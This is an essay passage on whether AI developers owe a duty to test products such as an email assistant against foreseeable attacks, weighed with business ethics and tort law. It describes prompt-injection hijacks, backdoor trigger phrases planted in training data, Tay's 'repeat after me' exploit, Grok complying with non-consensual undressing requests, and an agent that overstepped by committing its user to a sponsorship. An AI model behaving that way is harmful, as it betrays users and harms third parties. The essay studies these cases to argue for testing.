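Friedman also thought that executives must follow society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom," so being legal was not enough to make an action acceptable. At the end of the essay he quoted a narrower version from his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*, which requires companies to compete openly "without deception or fraud." Elrick and Thies, in an article about his argument, note that the words "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" appear only once in his writings, as the essay's headline. People who know only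 the headline can miss both limits.

These limits already rule out some untested releases. A firm that advertises its assistant as secure without ever testing it against attacks comes close to deceiving its customers. Ethical custom may require more, since leading developers regularly attack their own models and the ACM's code calls for thorough evaluation. But like the customary care standard, custom doesn't require a firm to test if none of its competitors do.

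The pollution example suggests that Friedman read ethical custom narrowly. Pollution harms people who have never dealt with the company, yet he grouped voluntary spending to reduce it with hiring the long-term unemployed and holding down prices to fight inflation. In *Capitalism and Freedom* he had treated such harms as a possible reason for government to act. He could therefore agree that someone should protect a correspondent's confidential letter and still say that legislators, not executives, should require it.

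This position is weak because executives who act for the owners can't have more moral freedom than the owners. Suppose one founder owns the whole email firm and has a duty not to expose strangers' letters carelessly. She can't get rid of that duty by selling shares and hiring a manager. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the legal scholar Christopher Stone argued that managers have rarely promised shareholders to maximise profits, since most shareholders bought their shares from other investors. Even a real promise wouldn't permit the firm to endanger someone else.

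Paying to make one's own product safe also differs from paying for a general social cause. The email firm created the assistant that thieves can hijack, whereas fighting inflation would mean paying to fix a problem it didn't create.

### Who should decide how much risk the public accepts

Friedman also objected on political grounds. He argued that an executive who spends company money on a social purpose is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use it, which makes him "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist." Voters didn't choose him and can't remove him. Friedman expected people to answer that urgent problems can't wait for politics. He replied that these people had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

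This objection has some force for AI testing. Whether the email firm has a duty to run the mass ransom test can depend on how much weight it gives to strangers' losses, and an elected legislature seems better placed than a product manager to set that weight. If the firm kept the assistant off the market for six more months, it would also be deciding that willing customers should go without it.

But a firm that releases an untested assistant is also deciding how much risk the public will bear, and the people who write to its users have no say in it either. The concern about legitimacy is also more convincing when applied to what developers do with their findings than to testing itself. Making a model refuse lawful questions limits what millions of people can do with it, while a developer that attacks its own product on its own computers limits nobody, and the results could help elected bodies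 decide what to require.

The objection also treats the absence of a testing law as a decision that the public accepts the risk, but legislatures can fail to act because they run out of time, disagree about details, give way to lobbying or leave the matter to negligence law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that the US government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. People with opposing views of AI's dangers support all of these measures. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, holds that American states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. On that view, others have more to do when Congress does nothing.

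Even vetoing a bill doesn't necessarily mean approving of what it would have stopped. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. One of his reasons was that smaller models, which the bill left out, might prove just as dangerous, so it would be strange for the developer of a smaller model to treat the veto as permission not to test.

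### Disagreement and the need for a common standard

A related argument starts from people's disagreement about safety. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people often need a common course of action even when they can't agree on what it should be. Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer made a similar point about constitutional law in 1997, arguing that law is valuable largely because it settles questions with authority, so that people can plan and cooperate without reopening the argument each time.

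On the settlement view, a public rule must determine how much testing developers owe, and until one exists, a developer wrongs nobody by choosing differently from its rivals. Suppose three firms sell email assistants. One tests its product for a week, another tests for three months, and the third spends its money on a feature that asks the user before sending anything. All three can give sincere reasons for their choices, and if one condemned the others, it would only be preferring its own opinion.

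The argument is persuasive for close cases such as the mass ransom test, where nobody could show whether an attack was likely enough to make the test a duty. But reasonable disagreement has limits. Where no speed limit is posted, sensible drivers may disagree about whether to drive at 30 or 40 miles an hour, but none thinks 100 is acceptable outside a school. The first round of hijacking tests is similarly clear. It cost $200,000 and was expected to save $960,000, so the firm could justify skipping it only by counting other people's losses at about a fifth of its own.

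The need to settle disagreements gives people a reason to make laws and to follow them once they exist, but where there is no law, a developer has nothing to defer to. Even a developer that does no testing has chosen its own, very low standard.

### Profiting from gaps in the law

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath defends what he calls the market failures approach, an answer to Friedman that accepts much of his case for profit. He argues that society lets companies pursue profit, instead of asking them to serve the public directly, because competition tends to make them produce what people want at low cost. This works only if, among other conditions, buyers can judge what they are buying and prices reflect all of a product's costs, including those that fall on other people. When these conditions fail, a company can profit by making others worse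 off, and the usual justification for seeking profit no longer applies.

Laws can correct many of these failures, but they are expensive to enforce and too blunt to cover every case. Heath therefore holds that managers must not exploit the failures that remain, even where the law allows it.

The email assistant meets neither condition. Customers can't tell from using it whether the firm ran any hijacking tests, and a correspondent whose letter leaks suffers a loss that the price doesn't include. If the firm skips the first round of tests, it keeps the money and leaves other people with a much larger expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pattern in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety while they could pass the costs to others, and stopped once regulation made them pay.

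Heath's approach avoids Friedman's complaint about private taxation because it doesn't ask companies to take up general social causes, such as hiring the long-term unemployed. A firm that declines to hire them isn't exploiting a market failure. But the approach gives little support to a duty to test against all foreseeable attacks. A test that costs far more than the harm it could prevent leaves society worse off, so the approach supports something close to reasonable care. Competition also makes it harder for one firm to hold back alone.

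Stone explained that gaps in the law last so long because lawmakers react to problems long after a company's engineers and chemists foresaw them, or could have, and because lawmakers rely on companies for many of the facts they need to write a good rule. Some of the damage done in the meantime may be irreversible.

The history of agent hijacking supports both points. Researchers publicly described the underlying weakness in language models in 2022. The EU's requirement that developers test the most powerful models by attacking them took effect nearly three years later, and it probably doesn't cover the email firm. If every developer waited for a law before looking for such weaknesses, legislators would have less evidence that they needed to pass one.

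### Safety outside the model

Some critics agree that somebody should deal with attacks but doubt that testing models will achieve much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a model's output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link or attachment, may read like an ordinary reminder about a deadline because the danger is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. They argue that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all.

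Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Someone could ask a truthful model to summarise real news stories and then add misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information contributed 50 times more to vaccine hesitancy than false information did.

They conclude that red teams should find out what attackers will soon be able to do with the latest models, so that other people can prepare defences. Red teams shouldn't ask whether people can misuse a model, they argue, because the answer is always yes. They want independent parties to lead the testing because developers benefit from not finding out. A developer that discovered its model could help hackers in ways it couldn't prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

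This is a good reason to distrust developers' own tests, but it doesn't excuse a developer for choosing not to know its system's weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor don't excuse developers either. They say red teaming is not useless, and that developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones. Their argument is mainly about people who misuse a model themselves, and they think it applies less strongly to attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, such as the email hijack.

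An email assistant asked to write to 500 strangers about an investment can't distinguish a fraudster from a fund manager, and more testing won't help much. But if a stranger's message makes the assistant forward last week's invoices, it has clearly gone wrong, whatever the stranger's plans. Context still matters, because a hijack does less harm when the assistant needs the user's approval before sending anything. However, a firm that built both the model and the product also designed that context, so the argument from context gives it a reason to test the whole product rather than leave the testing to others.

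In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main defences against misuse must be downstream, at the points where attackers use what a model has produced. For phishing, these include mail filters, browser protections and user training. Giving a model personal data about its users could help it judge their requests, but it would break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and would create new opportunities for theft. They do not oppose training models to refuse harmful requests, since this makes misuse harder for casual attackers.

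In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on what developers may release with resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that restrictions burden companies that aren't directly responsible for attacks and cut off people with legitimate uses, while rival models catch up within months. They would rather invest in defence, including AI-assisted red teaming for schools, hospitals and power grids. Yet they regard voluntary evaluation before release as one of the milder interventions, and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

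They have since put more responsibility on developers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to the original essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that deciding where each belongs takes skill. The weakness behind the email hijack seems to need work at both levels, because a product designer can limit the damage, but every product built on the model will inherit its tendency to follow instructions from strangers.

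Downstream defenders may also be too slow. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy paper on the hacking abilities of recent models, warns that defenders may not keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer barriers to doing so. If so, defenders will need the early warning that a developer's tests can provide.

### Testing by deployers and public institutes

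In 2024, two American non-profit groups, CDT and Data & Society, told the US government that testing a model on its own often fails to predict the risks of products built on it. A test may measure something irrelevant to the product. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users may be a reasonable sign that it could manipulate them, but it matters little in an app that only sets reminders. Deployers also adapt models to their own purposes and can bypass the developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

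Suppose a travel agency connects the email firm's model to the agency's booking system. The agency knows that the model can now issue refunds, and it can test whether someone posing as a customer could trick the model into sending a refund to the wrong account. The email firm may not know that the model can issue refunds.

But the agency can't do all the testing. An attacker might have planted documents in the training data that make the model obey any message containing a certain odd phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could send thousands of messages without using it. The developer has a better chance of finding the planted documents because it can inspect the data and trace their sources. Deployers also need information that only the developer has, so CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to document how fragile their safeguards are and how far their assessments apply to other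 products.

Others think the state should do this testing. UK AISI already tests some leading models before release. Its staff can consult government specialists on weapons and cyberattacks, don't profit from a launch, and can run the same tests on competing models. These are advantages in testing for the most serious attacks, but no public institute could test every email assistant.

UK AISI also can't test a model before release unless the developer voluntarily provides access, and its testers will learn less if they receive only the version with safeguards. A developer that wants the state to do the testing therefore still has a duty to provide the model early enough, answer the testers' questions and consider their results before launch.

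### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. In the travel agency example, one company might have collected the training data, the email firm trained the model, and the agency connected it to the refund system. If a thief then steals the refunds, each company can truthfully say that its contribution alone wouldn't have caused the loss.

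All three may still be responsible, each for its own carelessness, though in practice it is hard to work out who should have done what.

Some engineers don't seem to see this work as theirs. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* reports on interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not within their power, ability or responsibility to address. The researchers connect this with how engineers build AI systems from existing software that many people have worked on.

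Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, reviewed studies in which developers discussed their moral responsibilities, and examined the excuses associated with the problem of many hands. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), a news summary of the paper, gives four excuses and the replies to them:

| Excuse | What developers claim | Reply |
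|---|---|---|
| Intention | They answer only for the uses they intended | If they foresee misuse, they must at least design against it |
| Ignorance | They can't predict how people will use their systems | They select and refine the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse |
| Compulsion | Their employer told them to do it | The pressure is real, but they often have discretion over technical choices |
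| Inevitability | Some harm always comes with progress | If they expect harm, they have more reason to reduce it |

The reply about ignorance is too strong, because choosing training data tells a developer little about how a travel agency will use the model. The reply is more convincing for hijacking, which a developer can expect in any product that reads strangers' messages. Compulsion may partly excuse an engineer whose manager cancelled the tests over her objections, but not the firm, which gave the order.

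According to Devdiscourse, the paper draws on 12 empirical studies. These show that some developers make such excuses, but not what share do. Griffin and colleagues also found evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role. However, developers lack a strong community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard for them to act on their values.

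Even organisations that want a product tested may each leave the work to another. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if one person acts but each would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose that a developer and a deployer would each lose $800,000 if nobody tested a product, and that either could prevent the loss with a $200,000 test. If there are *n* possible testers and each leaves the test to the others with probability *q*, they are indifferent between testing and waiting when:

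$200,000 = $800,000 × *q*^(*n* − 1)

With two possible testers, *q*, the chance that any one of them does not test, is 25%, so the chance that neither tests is 0.25², or about 6%. If a public institute with the same stake joins them, *q* rises to 50% and the chance that none of the three tests is 0.5³, or 12.5%, twice what it was with two. The calculation assumes that they are all self-interested and decide separately. They could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who will run which test.

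### Dividing the work

In the travel agency example, a sensible agreement would assign the developer the tests that need access to the model or its training data. The developer would check for planted documents and measure how easily a stranger's message can override the user's instructions. The agency would test what a successful hijacker could do with refunds. If the model were powerful enough to help with major cyberattacks, a public institute could examine that danger, with the developer's help. Each would need to tell the others what it had and had not tested.

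Sharing a duty like this doesn't reduce it. If two lifeguards divide a beach and one goes home, the other can't keep watching only half. Similarly, a developer may leave a test to someone else only if it has good reason to believe that they can and will run it. If the email firm learns that the agency has never tested the refund system, it should either press the agency to test it or stop supplying the model for that purpose.

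The arguments about legitimacy and settlement also give good reasons to want public standards, especially for close cases such as the mass ransom test. A legislature or standards body could list the kinds of attack that developers must test every email assistant against before release, and say how much weight to give strangers' losses. An executive who believes only elected bodies should make these choices has a reason to support such a law, and can't consistently lobby against it while citing its absence as a reason not to test.

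## What counts as foreseeable, and whether the attacker's guilt excuses the developer

Even the full duty covers only foreseeable attacks. But people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether an attack was foreseeable, because the answer depends on how they describe the attack. They may also disagree about whether the developer is responsible at all when the attacker knowingly commits a crime.

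### Foreseen, foreseeable and imaginable attacks

A developer has foreseen an attack if its staff realised they had reason to expect it. An attack they missed was still foreseeable if a competent developer could have anticipated it. An attack is merely imaginable if someone can describe it but has no evidence that it would work or that anyone would try it.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) uses two examples to show why responsibility depends on what people could have foreseen. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will happen. But suppose an evil being has built a machine that kills a stranger if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you do this without knowing about the machine, you aren't to blame for the death, although your breathing caused it.

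The ordinary hijack is foreseeable, like the rock, even if nobody at the email firm has thought about it. The slow campaign of harmless messages is harder to classify. The engineer who raised it had no evidence that it would work, so she imagined the attack without foreseeing it.

Outsiders usually learn what a developer foresaw from its own records. *Operational Agency* notes that courts in product cases routinely treat a manufacturer's internal risk assessments as evidence of the hazards the manufacturer knew or could have known about. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) expects red-teaming results and audits to be used the same way in cases about crimes committed with AI. A developer that never tests leaves fewer such records, which is a good reason to judge it by what it could have foreseen.

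That standard has its own difficulty, because experts learn how an AI system behaves largely by testing it. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a draft law article, Rane argues that ordinary people can't reliably predict AI behaviour, and that what is foreseeable depends largely on how carefully the developer has investigated. Rane concludes that developers who keep their models' code private have an affirmative duty to investigate the models' behaviour thoroughly and explain it to outsiders.

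The argument risks being circular. If an attack is foreseeable only when testing would reveal it, a developer can't use foreseeability to decide which tests to run. It needs to start from information available before testing. The email firm knows what its assistant reads and can do, and it can look up published research and earlier incidents. It can draw up a threat model from these, and its first test results may then make further attacks foreseeable.

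### How broadly to describe an attack

Whether an attack is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. The same theft could be described as someone trying to trick an AI assistant, which any developer can foresee, or as a thief hiding one particular sentence in the footer of a fake delivery notice, which almost nobody could foresee.

British courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, someone knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing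 nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because, although a splash was foreseeable, nobody knew that the cover would react in the heat and cause an eruption. If the judges had described both accidents simply as burns, both claimants might have won.

The legal scholar Anat Lior considers how doctrines such as foreseeability apply to AI, and in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) she asks whether existing tort law can deal with the harm AI causes. In a post for the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), she discusses alignment failures, in which a system behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. She argues that courts should judge whether such a failure was foreseeable by its general type rather than by its details. Particular failures are hard to predict, but experts have warned about this type, and companies release their systems anyway. If courts demanded more detail, she argues, companies could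 use the unpredictability of their own products to avoid liability.

Two papers from 2026 support general foreseeability, the idea that a developer can expect failures without knowing exactly which ones will occur. *When AI output tips to bad* concerns lawyers who filed documents citing court cases that a model had invented. It argues that such inventions can be a calculable result of a model's design and the text it receives, and are therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. Rane instead emphasises that a model can respond differently to the same input, and calls AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable".

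Rane also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Perhaps the car had learned nothing about people who cross outside crosswalks. Or perhaps, Rane suggests, its training data contained no red-headed people doing so, and it failed only with them. A developer should expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. Nobody would predict a problem with red hair, but a test with a varied enough sample of pedestrians might reveal it.

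In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps to show that a developer owes some care, but argues that it doesn't show how to divide the fault when several parties contributed to the harm. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The developer and the user could both have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, so foreseeability alone doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to each.

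Krook thinks that when many agents from several companies work together, so many outcomes are possible that it would be very hard to prove a developer foresaw a particular crime. But Krook is writing about criminal law, and it makes sense to require more specific foresight before convicting someone than before expecting a firm to run a test.

If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, Ramakrishnan would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A hijacked assistant that sends a customer's invoices to a thief might qualify. This rule would help the customer after the theft, but the developer would still have to decide beforehand which attacks to test for.

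A very general description of an attack is as unhelpful for that decision as a very specific one. If the foreseeable attack is "someone will trick the assistant", the firm could claim to have tested against it after a single attempt, and a critic could call any later theft a breach of duty. If an attack is foreseeable only when its exact wording is, hardly any attack qualifies and the full duty requires almost nothing.

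The firm could instead classify attacks by their route and the harm they do. Suppose it lists four routes (incoming emails, the user's own requests, the training data and the stored model) and six harms, such as theft, fraud and deleted files. That makes 24 kinds of attack, and trying each one 20 times would take 480 tests. If the firm then divides each kind by five languages and four file formats, it has 480 kinds and needs 9,600 tests for the same product and the same attackers. People who agree that a developer must test against "all foreseeable attacks" could therefore still disagree by a factor of 20 about how many tests that requires.

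Defenders of the full duty and of reasonable care could both accept that an attack is foreseeable only if a competent developer could have identified, before release, the attacker's route, what the attacker would make the system do, and who would suffer. The developer must also have had access to some evidence that the attack might work or that someone might try it, such as a published experiment, an incident involving a similar product, or a result from its own tests.

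Under this test, a firm can't excuse itself by saying it had never seen the thief's exact sentence, which should satisfy defenders of the full duty. The test also excludes attacks that someone has only imagined, as defenders of reasonable care want. The ordinary hijack and the ransom attack count as foreseeable. The slow campaign doesn't yet, but it would if researchers showed that months of harmless messages could mislead a similar assistant.

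A new kind of attack should count as foreseeable once there is evidence of a related weakness, even if no one has suffered the attack yet. This answers a worry that defenders of the full duty might have about waiting for a first victim. Once developers knew that instructions in an email could hijack an assistant, they had reason to expect the same from instructions in a calendar invitation. The two sides would still disagree about how thoroughly to test against each foreseeable attack.

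### The attacker's free choice

Suppose the hijack was foreseeable, the firm didn't test for it, and a thief took a customer's invoices. The firm can still say that the thief did it.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained the appeal of this reply in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that people tracing a harm back to its cause usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. As the flames are dying out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the second man caused the forest fire.

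The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a moral version in 1981, which he called the principle of the intervening action. He imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. If Abrams refuses and the terrorists carry out their threat, they, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths. On this principle, the thief's informed choice to steal would seem to remove the email firm's responsibility for the theft.

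But Abrams had a strong moral reason to refuse, since he could prevent the attack only by doing something terrible himself. The email firm could have prevented the theft by running a week of tests, which would have wronged nobody. Gewirth's example shows that people needn't do wrong to stop others from doing wrong. It does much less to excuse someone who carelessly makes another person's crime easier.

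In ordinary life, we blame people whose carelessness helps someone else do harm. If a locksmith fits a lock without checking it, and it opens with any key, he shares the blame for the burglary that follows. The burglar's guilt is a poor excuse for the locksmith, because the customer bought the lock to keep burglars out. Someone who leaves a loaded gun within reach of a violent guest is also to blame if the guest shoots somebody.

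Hart and Honoré recognised that a person can be responsible for carelessly giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for about two hours to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. The court held him liable for the jewellery that a thief stole while he was away.

The email firm is like the locksmith in that its customers trust it with something private, their emails. It is also like the gun owner, because what it leaves within a criminal's reach can harm people who never hired it, in this case its customers' correspondents. The gun comparison exaggerates the danger, since an email assistant is not a weapon, but in both cases the careless party could have foreseen the crime and made it harder.

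### Enabling in tort law

The American legal scholar Robert Rabin collected cases of this kind in "Enabling Torts" (1999), such as lending a car to a dangerous driver and leaving the keys in a parked one. In each case, the claimant accuses the defendant of increasing the chance that someone else will do harm.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary of American law that Abraham and Kendrick quote, someone else's misconduct doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that misconduct was likely. This holds even if the misconduct is a crime. Without this rule, a person with a duty to guard against theft would be excused whenever a theft occurred.

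Liability for enabling someone else's wrongdoing has limits. American courts have disagreed about whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car must pay for an accident that a thief causes. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig applied the idea to insecure software in "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime" (2005). They argued that software companies left customers to bear the losses when criminals exploited weaknesses in poorly designed products, and proposed a new tort that would make a company liable if its careless security enabled a foreseeable cybercrime. American courts haven't generally adopted the tort, but the moral argument fits the email firm well, because the thief needs a weakness in the firm's own product.

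California has ruled out a related excuse. Under AB 316, a law Yao discusses, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself simply by claiming that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't stop a developer from arguing that a human attacker was to blame.

Holding only the attacker responsible can leave nobody to answer for the harm, since attackers are often anonymous or beyond the reach of the police. Krook examined 20 outcomes for the parties to crimes involving AI agents. The party was clearly liable in one and escaped liability in nine, while in the other ten, liability depended on knowledge, intent or negligence. The count overstates the gap in liability because it includes the AI agents, which the law can't punish. A developer that took proper care also shouldn't be blamed just because there is nobody else to punish.

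Blaming a careless developer doesn't have to excuse the attacker. The firm is to blame for leaving the invoices exposed, even though the thief is guilty of stealing them. The thief has usually done something worse, because he meant to cause the loss, but his guilt doesn't reduce the firm's fault.

### Dual use and the hammer maker

In a hijack, the attacker makes the product work against the person using it. When the attacker is the user, the product may be doing what its developer designed it to do. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, though people often use the term more loosely for anything that can serve good or harmful ends.

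Trusilo and Danks argue that developers of civilian AI bear some moral responsibility for its reasonably foreseeable uses in conflict, even unintended ones. In one of their examples, the defence contractor Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used a version of a language model from EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. In another case, from 2022, researchers at a drug discovery company used their own AI model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

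One objection is that nobody holds a hammer manufacturer responsible for what people do with hammers. One reply is that AI differs from earlier dual-use technology because it can improve many other technologies at once, and its developers know this.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a hammer maker can also foresee that someone will eventually use a hammer as a weapon. A more important difference may be that an AI developer can sometimes block a harmful use while leaving the useful ones intact, whereas nobody can make a hammer that drives nails but won't break a skull. Testing can help the developer find out when such a block is possible. When the harmful use looks exactly like the useful one, as when a fraudster asks for a polite business email, the developer's position is closer to the hammer maker's.

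Trusilo and Danks think developers can reduce or even eliminate this responsibility by acting on what they foresee. They recommend testing models before release, building in hidden marks that help investigators trace a model or its output, and monitoring for harmful use. In their testing method, which is not adversarial, the developer compares what a panel of ordinary people and a panel of experts achieve with the same system. For example, if students using the system could plan a military operation almost as well as experienced commanders, the developer would know that it gives dangerous abilities to people who lacked them.

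The email firm could study fraud the same way, by asking a panel of students and a panel of fraud investigators to plan a scam against fictional victims, with and without the assistant. This would show how much the assistant helps a beginner, but little about whether strangers can hijack it, so the firm would still need to attack the assistant itself.

Testing alone can't reduce a developer's responsibility. If the students became expert fraudsters and the firm released the assistant unchanged, the firm would be more to blame than before the test, because it would now have foreseen the harm. Trusilo and Danks therefore expect developers to use the results to make harmful uses harder or less likely before release.

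### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had gotten it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. He didn't explain the oversight. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had repeated their words and added them to its vocabulary.

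Microsoft may well have failed to foresee that exact trick, but it could have foreseen that strangers would use public messages to make Tay publish abuse. Motherboard criticised the company for overlooking how common abusive language was on Twitter. There was also a precedent from 2015, when the website Gawker got an automated Coca-Cola Twitter account to repeat lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The attack on Tay counts as foreseeable because the route, the harm and the victims were all easy to identify.

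According to Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016), Microsoft had stress-tested Tay to make sure that people had a positive experience. The company had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China without comparable abuse, but that was poor evidence of how Twitter users would treat Tay. Rane proposes that courts ask whether a developer tested a representative sample of real uses, and Tay's real users included people who wanted to break it.

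If the "repeat after me" explanation is right, a tester who set out to embarrass Microsoft could have found the weakness in minutes, and the company could have removed the function or filtered its output. If the problem came mainly from what Tay learned from thousands of conversations, a short test might have missed it. Microsoft would have needed to simulate a hostile crowd or release Tay to a small group first.

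Lee blamed a coordinated attack but didn't treat the attackers' guilt as an excuse. He wrote that Microsoft took full responsibility for not seeing the possibility in advance.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published many of the results as public replies. In ten minutes on 2 January 2026, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis, and found that Grok fully complied with at least 21. Some of Grok's images from this period sexualised children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, a figure that includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

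This attack needed no ingenuity, since users could simply ask. It was easy to foresee, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that xAI's video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The head of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Reuters that the group had warned that same month about this kind of misuse. Given these public warnings, xAI had probably foreseen the attack.

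Musk emphasised the users' guilt, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The users acted freely, and many did serious wrong. But the likelihood of such requests was the main reason to think the feature dangerous, so the requests can't excuse its release. Grok also produced the images and published them from its own account, which makes xAI's part in the harm more direct than that of a decorator who leaves a door unlocked.

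Little is publicly known about how xAI tested the feature before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the company failed to look for the problem or found it and launched the feature anyway. In late January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions. EU law already required very large platforms to assess such risks, so in Europe X had a legal duty as well as an ethical one.

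A test would have taken little effort. After X announced restrictions in mid-January, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often warning it that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests in the first round. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests, so xAI could have built stronger safeguards.

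If xAI already knew what Grok would do, another test would have made a difference only if someone at the company was willing to delay or restrict the feature. In January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying users, and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could have taken the same steps before launch without discovering anything new.

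## Whether testing against every foreseeable attack is possible

Developers can accept that an attacker's guilt doesn't excuse them and still object that nobody could test a language model against every foreseeable attack. If they are right, a duty to do so seems to demand the impossible.

### Ought implies can

This objection rests on the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. In the legal philosopher John Gardner's formal version for duties, a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, adds that they must also have the opportunity. A surgeon on a delayed train has the skill to operate on a patient across town but not the opportunity, so on this view she has no obligation to operate at that moment.

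The objection to the full duty then runs as follows:

1. A developer has a duty to test its system against all foreseeable attacks only if it can.
2. No developer can test a system that accepts ordinary language against all foreseeable attacks.
3. So no developer has a duty to do so.

Developers who can't test against every foreseeable attack could still have a duty to test against the ones they can. Likewise, if someone owes $10,000 but has only $6,000, the lender can still expect the $6,000.

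Philosophers also disagree about how much follows from the principle that "ought" implies "can". According to *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?* (2004), people in these disputes rarely reject the principle altogether. They usually say that the arguments for it support only a weak form, which doesn't establish their opponents' conclusions.

People who cause their own inability to act are a difficult case for the principle that "ought" implies "can". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) discuss experiments in which participants judged that someone ought to do a thing he couldn't do, but only when he was to blame for being unable to do it. For example, many people would say that a babysitter who gets too drunk to look after a child still ought to look after the child. These experiments show how people use the word "ought", but not whether they are right. Defenders of the principle can reach a similar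 verdict by saying that the babysitter had a duty not to get drunk. On either view, a firm that can't test its systems because it dismissed its security team has a poor excuse for not testing them.

### Counting the attacks

Whether a developer can test against every foreseeable attack depends on what the tests have to cover. Suppose testers know 20 techniques for attacking a model, and an attacker can combine any three of them, which gives (20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140 combinations. If the product works in 50 languages and could do 30 kinds of harm, testing each combination once in every language for every kind of harm would take 1,140 × 50 × 30 = 1.71 million tests.

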